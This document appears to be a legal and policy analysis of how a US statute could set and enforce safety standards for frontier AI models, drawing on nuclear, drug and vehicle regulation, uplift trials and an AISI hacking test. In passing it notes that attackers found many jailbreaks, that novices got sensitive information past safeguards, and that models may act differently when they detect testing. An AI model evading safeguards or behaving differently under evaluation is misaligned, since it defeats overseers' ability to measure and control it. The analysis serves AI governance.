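Suppose testers send the model 3,000 dangerous requests and its safeguards stop every one. If the public makes 100,000 such requests a year, the test results are compatible with about 100 of them getting through. To support a failure rate of 1 in a million, the testers would need 3 million requests without a failure.

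The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers look for weaknesses, and can repeat and share any method that works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Testers who use known methods learn little about how well the safeguards will work against new ones.

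Direct evidence about catastrophes is even harder to get. As an example of what a developer might try to prove, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 10^-7 a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the rule of three, ruling out that level of risk from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

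### Estimates built from component failures

Reactor analysts have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The limit used with the NRC's safety goals is one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, and showing from experience that the rate is lower would require 100 reactors to run for 300 years without damage. Analysts therefore estimate the rate from the failures of individual parts, which are common enough to count. Ziosi and colleagues describe how analysts use event trees to follow what could happen after something goes wrong, and fault trees to trace a failure back to its causes.

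In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 50 years. It has two emergency generators, and a pump that can cool the core without either of them. If 100 such plants test both generators every month, engineers get 2,400 results a year. Suppose 24 of those tests fail, a rate of 1 in 100. If the generators failed independently, both would fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000. If the pump fails 1 time in 20, the estimated frequency of core damage from this sequence is

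1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

Analysts can make this estimate without any plant having suffered core damage, but they need a reasonably complete list of the ways an accident can start, parts that will keep behaving much as they did in testing, and data on failures that disable several parts at once.

An AI model has no separate part whose only job is to refuse to help with weapons, so developers cannot collect decades of failure data on one. An update may change how the whole model behaves. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so one successful attack may work on all of them. Using a second model as a filter helps less if the same trick fools both. Unlike a reactor's generator, a model also faces opponents who study how to make it fail.

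Researchers have begun to adapt the reactor method anyway. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that others have applied to nine cybersecurity risks. Analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate the attack's chance of success and cost without AI, and use a model's test scores to estimate how much the model would help at each step. This makes assumptions visible and can show which steps matter most. But the link between a test score and a real attack is uncertain, and for some risks, such as losing control of a model, there is no relevant history. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty by seeming more precise than they are.

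A regulator therefore could not responsibly find that the model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below a specific small number. That alone would not rule out approval under nuclear law, because the NRC licensed the existing plants under fixed engineering requirements, including wide margins and backup systems. An AI regulator following that example would need to know how much margin a safeguard has and whether the backups fail independently, and developers cannot yet show either reliably.

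### Human trials of AI assistance

Drug law would require controlled experiments. Researchers can run these by comparing people who have access to AI models with people who have only the internet. They call the improvement from model access "uplift".

The largest such laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. One group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

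| Result | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not statistically significantly, and tended to get further through the steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

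This trial has most of the design features FDA looks for in a well-controlled study. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, assigned participants at random, and kept the people judging the results from knowing who had used AI. But drugmakers usually run trials to show that a drug has an effect. This developer would want to show that its model has almost none, and failing to find a difference is not enough to prove that.

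With so few successes in either group, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it to 2.6 times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By standard approximations, if AI made no difference, a trial would need roughly 620 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of ruling out a doubled success rate, about eight times as many as Active Site recruited.

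The legal consequence of the trial therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. On this evidence, the developer would fail if it had to show that its model gives novices no substantial help, as a drugmaker must show that its product is safe, and the government would fail if it had to show that the model does give them such help.

The trial's outcome was also what FDA would call a surrogate. Nobody could ethically test whether AI helps people carry out a biological attack, so the researchers measured laboratory skills that an attacker might need. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

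The models are now out of date as well. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the participants' chats and notebooks and reports that wrong advice from the models caused some of the failures. In one core task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used the right pieces and method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been 41 percent instead of 21 percent. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but the reanalysis cannot show how much.

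Results from computer-based tests are very different. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available. The experts had worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

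This study is also limited because participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online. Even so, the effect was large and the statistical evidence for it was strong. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Both results can be correct, because someone may be able to answer a question about an experiment without being able to perform it. A regulator would have to decide which outcome matters, much as the FDA did when it accepted plaque removal as the outcome for aducanumab. The evidence of uplift is good if the outcome is better answers, but if it is success in a laboratory, the evidence is inconclusive and concerns older models.

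Other trials do not resolve this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies since 2023, several of which had 30 participants or fewer. Besides the two studies above, it lists some that found no significant uplift and one that measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Larger trials are possible but slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a new trial every six months to check the quicker computer tests, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost. It also notes that rigorous long-term studies do not fit companies' release schedules. Drug law would require a company to delay the release until the study was finished.

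Expert judgment is a poor substitute for these trials. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), conducted before the Active Site results were known. Hong and colleagues report a forecast success rate of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Numerical estimates of catastrophic risk often depend on similar judgments, about steps that nobody can test.

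### A hacking test with a clear result

Vehicle law would require a repeatable test with a measurable result, and such tests exist for hacking skill. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A model solves the test if it takes over the network without human help. Unlike in the institute's earlier tests, the designers had not deliberately left a way in.

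AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
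| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This nearly meets the definition of objectivity in *Chrysler*. AISI can rerun the test under the same conditions, and whether a model controls the network does not depend on anyone's opinion. A model's behavior varies between runs, but 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent in this test.

The test measured what the models could do, not how safe they were in public use. AISI turned off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Results from one network also do not show how often a model would succeed against other networks.

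The more serious problem for a regulator is how quickly models became able to solve the test. AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. By comparison, NHTSA gave carmakers five years to meet its 2024 standard for automatic braking, and has proposed giving them two more years.

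If the law set the limit at solving Zero Energy, the test would still correctly identify both Astra models as over it. But once every new model can solve the test, the regulator couldn't use it to distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. The regulator would have to ban all of them, build a harder test, or test whether each model's safeguards prevent the attack.

Testing the safeguards would be closer to vehicle law, under which the government tests the product as sold. A regulator could publish a set of attacks and require the model to resist 99.9 percent of them. Developers might then protect against the published attacks and neglect others, much as manufacturers tuned air bags for an adult dummy. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may not hold in ordinary use.

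Solving a hacking test proves that a model has the skill, but failing one is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. The model may have failed only because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

### How developers decide what risk to accept

No federal agency sets a limit on catastrophic AI risk, so developers choose their own. According to Ziosi and colleagues, leading developers generally use capability thresholds, which are descriptions of skills that would make a model much more dangerous. What happens when a model reaches a threshold varies:

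- Meta's framework uses thresholds as tripwires that can lead it to stop developing a model or not release it.
- Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs to trigger stricter safety and security measures.

Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, partly because trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November 2026, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI released the model even though it had reached the threshold, so whether the release was acceptable depended on the safeguards, which AISI had turned off for its test.

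Some developers compare a new model with those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a competing model. Evaluators checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and that the results were not statistically significant. Reflection used the results as one input in judging how much risk the release would add.

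This comparison makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can already use an equally capable one. But if every company accepts slightly more risk than its competitors, total risk can rise without any company exceeding its own limit. Reactor and drug law do not let an applicant rely solely on someone else's product being just as dangerous.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The companies also kept a lot of discretion, saying for instance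 that they "may consider" a pause.

These scores measure what companies have written down, not how carefully they act. A company could have a vague framework and excellent engineers. Vague wording can also be reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will do, as the NRC's experience with "adequate protection" suggests. But the NRC is a public agency with no stake in selling electricity, whereas a developer interprets its own vague limit and profits from the release.

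In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues add two criticisms that matter for a legal standard. Companies often leave no safety margin for skills their tests missed or safeguards that later fail. They also tend to judge each danger separately, without explaining how they decide whether the combined risk is acceptable. For example, a model could pass on biology, hacking and loss of control while being just under the limit for each.

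Capability thresholds do have the important advantage of being testable. A developer can find out whether its model solves a hacking test, but not whether the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk of a disaster. The thresholds' weakness is that measuring a capability doesn't establish the risk, so a company still has to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough, or why its safeguards make a model above it safe enough.

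Some developers have begun to write such explanations as safety cases for particular risks. Buhl and colleagues explain that the writer has to start by assuming the system is unsafe. However, a safety case cannot rule out a danger its writer has not thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create false confidence when risks are hard to model.

Outside auditors can check part of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access to confidential information and is a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because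 companies keep changing their systems.

### What a regulator could find about the model

A regulator with access to the invented model and competent testers could make some findings in December 2026, but not others:

| Possible finding | Could the regulator make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can take over a hardened test network | Yes | Testers can repeat the attack and record the result |
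| The model helps novices answer hard biology questions | Yes | A controlled trial on computers can detect a large effect |
| The developer ran the tests its framework requires | Usually | Auditors can check records, but cannot exclude deception |
| The safeguards resist a fixed set of attacks at a stated rate | Yes | Testers can count failures and calculate an upper bound |
| The safeguards will resist new attacks at that rate | No | The tested attacks may not resemble the new ones |
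| The model gives novices no substantial help in a laboratory | No | The largest trial was too small and used older models |
| The annual chance of a catastrophe is below a stated small number | No | Analysts lack the failure data to calculate it |
| The model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Rarely | The answer usually depends on the same missing number |

In an extreme case, a regulator might be able to make the last finding, which the FRONTIER Act would require. If the model had no working safeguards and did little that existing models could not, the regulator could reasonably conclude, without calculating the risk precisely, that the benefits were too small to justify it. For a useful model with fairly good safeguards, two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

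Most of the findings that can be made about the model concern specific dangers or precautions. The developer could not establish the findings it would need to prove that the model as a whole is safe. Reactor and drug law would put the burden of proof on the developer, so the regulator would have to withhold approval. Under vehicle law, the developer could release the model once it met every published test, and the regulator would then have to prove a defect to get it off the market.

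## What an AI statute could state and how it could be enforced

If researchers cannot yet show whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who must prove what under the statute. Laws and bills on reactors, drugs, vehicles and AI suggest four ways to word the standard. In the invented provisions below, the Administrator is the head of whichever agency Congress chooses, and a covered model is one above the legal threshold.

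### Four ways to write the standard

An open standard would follow the Atomic Energy Act:

> No developer may release a covered model unless the Administrator finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection against catastrophic risk.

The developer would bear the burden of proof, because it could not release the model without the finding. If the agency refused, the developer could ask it for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. The judges would check the agency's procedure, reasons and evidence, but would not decide for themselves how much protection is adequate. The developer's best arguments would probably be that the agency had approved a similar model on the same evidence, or had refused for a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk.

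A balancing test would resemble FDA's approach to drugs and the benefit test in the FRONTIER Act:

> The Administrator shall approve a covered model only if its expected public benefits, beyond those of models already available, outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The phrase about models already available would keep a developer from claiming benefits that its customers can get from other models. The developer would again bear the burden of proof and could contest a refusal with its own estimates. But the evidence supports a wide range of estimates, so a court would probably uphold either an approval or a refusal if the agency had explained its figures and considered the main benefits and harms.

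A fault standard, like the release ban in the final text of SB 1047, would work through lawsuits:

> No developer may release a covered model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

The government would have to sue and prove the violation, normally by showing that it more likely than not occurred. The court itself would decide whether the risk was unreasonable, instead of reviewing an agency's decision. The developer could argue in its defense that a further precaution would have cost too much for the risk it removed. That defense would fail for the $100 million safeguard in the earlier example, although a developer could skip that safeguard under the FRONTIER Act's test. The main drawback is that the case might not begin until after the release.

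Senate negotiators have considered pairing a duty of care with a power to act earlier. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

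The last option is to delegate the power to set tests:

> The Administrator shall set, by rule, objective tests of covered models' capabilities and safeguards. No developer may release a model that fails one.

Under a statute modeled on vehicle regulation, the agency would have to justify each test before applying it. A developer could ask a court to strike down a test as unrepeatable or impracticable, the grounds on which manufacturers won in *Chrysler* and *Paccar*. Once a test was in force, the developer would certify that its model passed, and an agency that disagreed would have to prove that the model failed. A model that passed every test could go on sale even if officials thought it dangerous for a reason that no test covered.

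Congress would also have to decide who runs the tests. Stan describes this question as the main dispute in the Senate talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, favors a federal role.

### What the courts would allow

Under any of these wordings, Congress would have to grant the power clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for agency action of major economic and political importance. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that this rule would apply to approving AI models. They found no agency with general authority over AI capabilities. The statute should therefore name the most important powers, such as the power to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

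*Loper Bright* (2024) matters most for open terms such as "adequate protection". The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. But the Court accepted that Congress may leave a question to an agency, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". One of the Court's examples came from nuclear law, in which Congress told the NRC to define a "substantial safety hazard" by regulation. An AI statute could do the same:

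> "Adequate protection" has the meaning that the Administrator gives it by rule.

A court would then ask whether the Administrator had stayed within the power that Congress granted and had reasoned properly.

Congress should also state whether regulators should consider cost. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In 2015 it held that the same agency had to consider cost before finding it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants. If an AI statute did not mention cost, judges would have to decide which ruling applied.

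Giving an agency this much freedom invites a challenge under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that courts have applied leniently. The Supreme Court upheld the air quality provision in 2001, and in 2025 it upheld a broad power to set the fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies. A duty to provide adequate protection against catastrophic risk, defined by numbers of deaths and amounts of damage, would probably pass as well, though a bare instruction to make AI "safe" would be easier to challenge.

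The *Benzene* case of 1980 is a greater obstacle to rules than to approvals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level was safe, without showing how much danger remained at 10 parts per million. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that the agency first had to find a significant risk that its rule would reduce. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well call one in a thousand significant. He did not require a precise estimate of the risk, and he allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

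Stevens was interpreting a workplace statute, so Congress could assign the burden of proof differently for AI. Under the open standard or the balancing test, the developer would bear it. An agency that set tests would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Congress could reduce that vulnerability by declaring in the statute that a model with a named capability, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, poses a significant risk. The agency would then have to prove only that a model has the capability, which testers can measure.

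Developers could also argue that requiring a license to release a model amounts to requiring a license to speak. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, and the text that people use models to produce. They think courts are less likely to protect model weights, which instruct a machine rather than convey ideas between people. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

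If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the licensing law would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, according to Mark and Scher. The government would also have to justify each refusal. This would remove the main advantage of reactor-style approval, which is that the developer must prove its model is safe enough.

Courts do not demand those safeguards when a law is neutral about what people say. A test of whether a model can break into a network comes close to regulating conduct, and courts have upheld several restrictions on software that were based on what the software does. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a pathogen is closer to regulating content, so the government would have to tailor it narrowly to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could do so for biological weapons. They cite a 2010 case in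 which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in how to resolve conflicts peacefully. As a precaution, Congress could provide that the burden shifts to the government if a court finds that the Constitution requires it.

### The debate over approval before release

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator probably demands more evidence than the firm would, so the firm tests more. The firm also has reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next product.

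Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI only partly meets the conditions that make this system work for drugs:

- **A defined product.** A drug is a particular molecule. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs its own approval.
- **Known risks.** Drug researchers know how to look for liver damage and how to measure it. AI researchers may not be able to list every way a model could cause harm, let alone assign probabilities.
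- **Visible testing.** Clinical trials involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside scientists, so FDA knows they are taking place. AI companies can test a model privately and have incentives to limit what they share.
- **Visible developers.** A company can hardly market a new medicine in secret. A small laboratory or a foreign company might train a model without the regulator's knowledge, although the largest training runs need data centers that officials could monitor.

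Approval at release could also come too late for an AI model. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can copy and use a model before it is released.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for AI approval may not exist yet but could develop. In 1906 Congress let the government remove bad drugs from the market, and it required review before sale only in the 1930s, as the science of testing improved. Reporting duties and better evaluations could similarly prepare the way for AI approval. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting is dangerous because society might not easily recover from the first catastrophe. Since they wrote, hacking tests have become good enough to support a decision about that capability, but the evidence on biology is still unsettled. Approval is therefore easier to justify for specific capabilities than for the safety of a model as a whole.

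Companies may not fulfill duties that apply after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing controls in stages, starting before training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission to begin training. These controls would cover models that are used internally or stolen. But a regulator can test very little before a model exists, so it would have to accept less assurance at that stage, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it let construction of the Fermi reactor begin.

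In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central regulator. He thinks government is unlikely to adapt fast enough, and that models are a poor target for regulation because developers adjust them almost weekly. He would let developers opt in to certification by competing private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

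Because models change, Ball proposes regulating the company and its practices, which any of the four wordings could include. His proposal to give certified developers legal protection is harder to defend. It would weaken one of the few existing pressures on developers, the threat of having to compensate victims, in return for approval from a certifier the developer chose. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to work well from the start.

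### A floor that cannot fall

ARI's blueprint of August 2026 would give the government the central role. It would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework that covers five areas of risk and meets federal minimum standards.

ARI distinguishes between compliance, which means that a developer follows its own framework, and adequacy, which means that the framework meets the federal standards. Under ARI's plan, private auditors could eventually do much of the compliance checking, but the government would always have to judge adequacy itself. The company that promised only one biological test would pass an audit in Illinois, but a federal examiner under ARI's plan could find its framework inadequate.

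Other advocacy groups share the blueprint's central demand. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations asked for binding safety standards that the government, not AI companies, would set.

Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would revise its standards on a fixed cycle but could never lower the public's margin of safety. It could relax a technical requirement if advances in safety science kept that margin intact. The NRC's backfit rule has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes the agency justify new demands on existing plants but not relaxations. Under a rule like ARI's, the NRC could drop its requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable only by showing that the public would be no less safe.

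Protection against new requirements matters less for AI models already in use than for reactors. A reactor's owner invests billions of dollars in a plant that may run for decades. Developers replace their models far sooner, and can add a filter to a model on their own servers without rebuilding it. Customers still need some stability, so a statute could allow time to comply when the danger is not urgent. A hospital that relies on a model for its records, for example, could suffer if a new rule forced the developer to withdraw it overnight. New requirements don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can make strangers add safeguards to their copies. The regulator would have to decide before such a release whether the protection was adequate.

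A strict floor could also block sensible trade-offs. When NHTSA let manufacturers weaken air bags in 1997, it reduced the danger to children while accepting that more unbelted adults might die. A rule against lowering any margin of safety might have prevented this change. An AI regulator could face a similar choice if filters on biology questions hampered vaccine researchers during an epidemic. ARI's exception would not clearly help, because nobody can measure a model's overall margin of safety. Congress could instead let the regulator relax one protection if it finds, with published reasons, that total catastrophic risk will not rise.

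ARI would allow emergency orders that take effect immediately for dangers that the standards miss. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. After such a request, the order would stay in force while the court considered it, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, by comparison, could last up to 45 days, and the developer would have to request a hearing.

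To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. A bill should specify the courts' usual test for substantial evidence, not the drug-law standard, which requires controlled studies that nobody could run in three days.

### Three layers in one statute

Congress could combine several of these ideas in one law, with a minimum that ignores cost, improvements that depend on cost, and tests that serve as evidence:

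| Layer | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Minimum | "The Administrator shall require the measures needed for adequate protection against catastrophic risk, without regard to cost." |
| Improvements | "The Administrator may require a further measure if it would substantially reduce catastrophic risk at a justified cost." |
| Tests | "A model that passes the current published tests is presumed to meet the minimum, unless other evidence shows that it does not." |

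The hypothetical model described earlier can break into a company network and help with virology. Nobody can calculate its chance of causing a catastrophe, so the rules would have to define adequate protection through measures that people can check, as the NRC did with engineering requirements for older reactors. The rules might require safeguards that stop 99.9 percent of a set of attacks, separate monitoring that works even if the filters fail, secure storage of the weights, and a proven way to shut the model off.

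If the safeguards stopped all 3,000 attacks in the test, the developer would benefit from the presumption. If attackers then found a method that worked half the time, that evidence would rebut the presumption even though the model had passed the test, and the Administrator could require a fix regardless of cost.

The second layer would cover what remains. Suppose 100 dangerous requests a year still succeed. A new filter would cost $6 million a year and stop 60 of them, at $100,000 each. Human review would cost $30 million and stop 80. Review would therefore cost $24 million more than the filter and stop 20 more requests, at $1.2 million each. The Administrator can compare the two measures this way without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. But whether it is worth $1.2 million to stop one more request depends on how often such a request leads to disaster, which officials would still have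 to judge.

Developers could object that the first layer amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that a powerful model is adequately safe. It would ban a model whose safeguards failed the required tests. For other models, the Administrator could start with a limited release on the developer's own servers, where less assurance is needed because the developer can still withdraw the model. A standard that is too weak is at least as serious a danger. An agency under pressure could define adequate protection as whatever the leading companies already do, and the courts would have no independent measure to correct it by.

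A minimum safety standard set without regard to cost might also block a model that prevents disasters. Judge Williams feared something similar with reactors, where a costly rule could cause a deadly energy shortage. Congress could let the Administrator count a model's reductions in catastrophic risk as well as its increases, while ignoring revenue and convenience. A model that repairs flaws in power-grid software, for example, would get credit for those repairs. Developers would claim such credit for almost every model, so the statute should require evidence of risk reduction as strong as the evidence it requires about the dangers.

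The tests could become obsolete before they take effect. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment commonly takes up to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

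Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, that open consultation helps keep regulated companies from capturing the agency. Congress could therefore keep the full process for the minimum standard and allow a faster one for replacing tests. Each test could expire after six months, so that developers could not keep relying on one that every new model passes.

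The law might also favor large companies. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Khan likewise warns that audits and evaluations under OpenAI's plan could hinder startups reaching the frontier. Spending thresholds and publicly funded testing would reduce this burden but could not eliminate it, because a small company's dangerous model needs the same safeguards as a large company's.

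Khan points out that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests existed, neither set of rules would work for a time. A layered statute should therefore leave the state laws in force at least until the Administrator has issued the first standards.

### Penalties and stop orders

The penalty should depend on which layer a developer has violated:

| Violation | Main remedy | What the government must prove | How the developer could contest it |
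|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without meeting the minimum | An order to stop or restrict the model, and a fine based on worldwide revenue | That the developer lacked approval or no longer meets the minimum | Fast court review while the order stays in force |
| Not adding a required improvement | A daily fine after a deadline | That the deadline passed | A challenge to the cost and benefit findings before the deadline |
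| Failing a published test | Loss of the presumption, and a hold on release until the developer proves adequacy another way | That the testers followed the procedure | A repeat test or other evidence of safety |
| Hiding or falsifying results | A large fine and a ban on new releases until the developer corrects the record | That the statement was false or misleading | A trial |
| Creating an imminent danger | An emergency order lasting 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Present or imminent severe harm | A prompt court hearing |

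Regulators should use stop orders mainly when a model fails to meet the minimum safety standard, because no fine can compensate for a catastrophe. A stop order would be excessive when a developer has only failed to make an improvement required beyond the minimum, since a model that meets the minimum gives adequate protection by definition. Fines should be large enough to influence a company's decisions. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002 percent of revenue. A fine of 3 percent, the European rate, would be $1.5 billion.

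An AI statute should probably require the agency to seek large fines in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. An agency that fined AI developers in its own hearings could face the same objection. A stop order is meant to prevent harm rather than punish, so Congress has more freedom to let the agency issue one without going to court first.

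In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) lists similar remedies, including a ban on deploying further models until a developer corrects a violation. Such a ban could deter violations more than a fine, because a developer's future income depends on its next model. One of Anthropic's suggestions for preventing abuse of these powers is to let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would make the first layer fail whenever the evaluators missed something. Another suggestion is to require the agency to seek remedies through a lawsuit, with temporary orders for urgent cases. This would check officials without limiting what evidence they may use.

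The statute must also specify what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, as Khan describes it, developers could release a model if CAISI did not finish its evaluation in time, and even an unfavorable evaluation could not block the release. An understaffed agency would then provide little protection. FDA also has a deadline, but a drug does not go on sale just because the agency misses it. ARI would similarly halt deployment while a safeguard's adequacy was in dispute.

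Keeping a model off the market until the agency decides protects the public better, but it would let a slow or hostile agency ban the model by doing nothing. Congress could therefore let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date. The court would not have to judge the model's safety, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.
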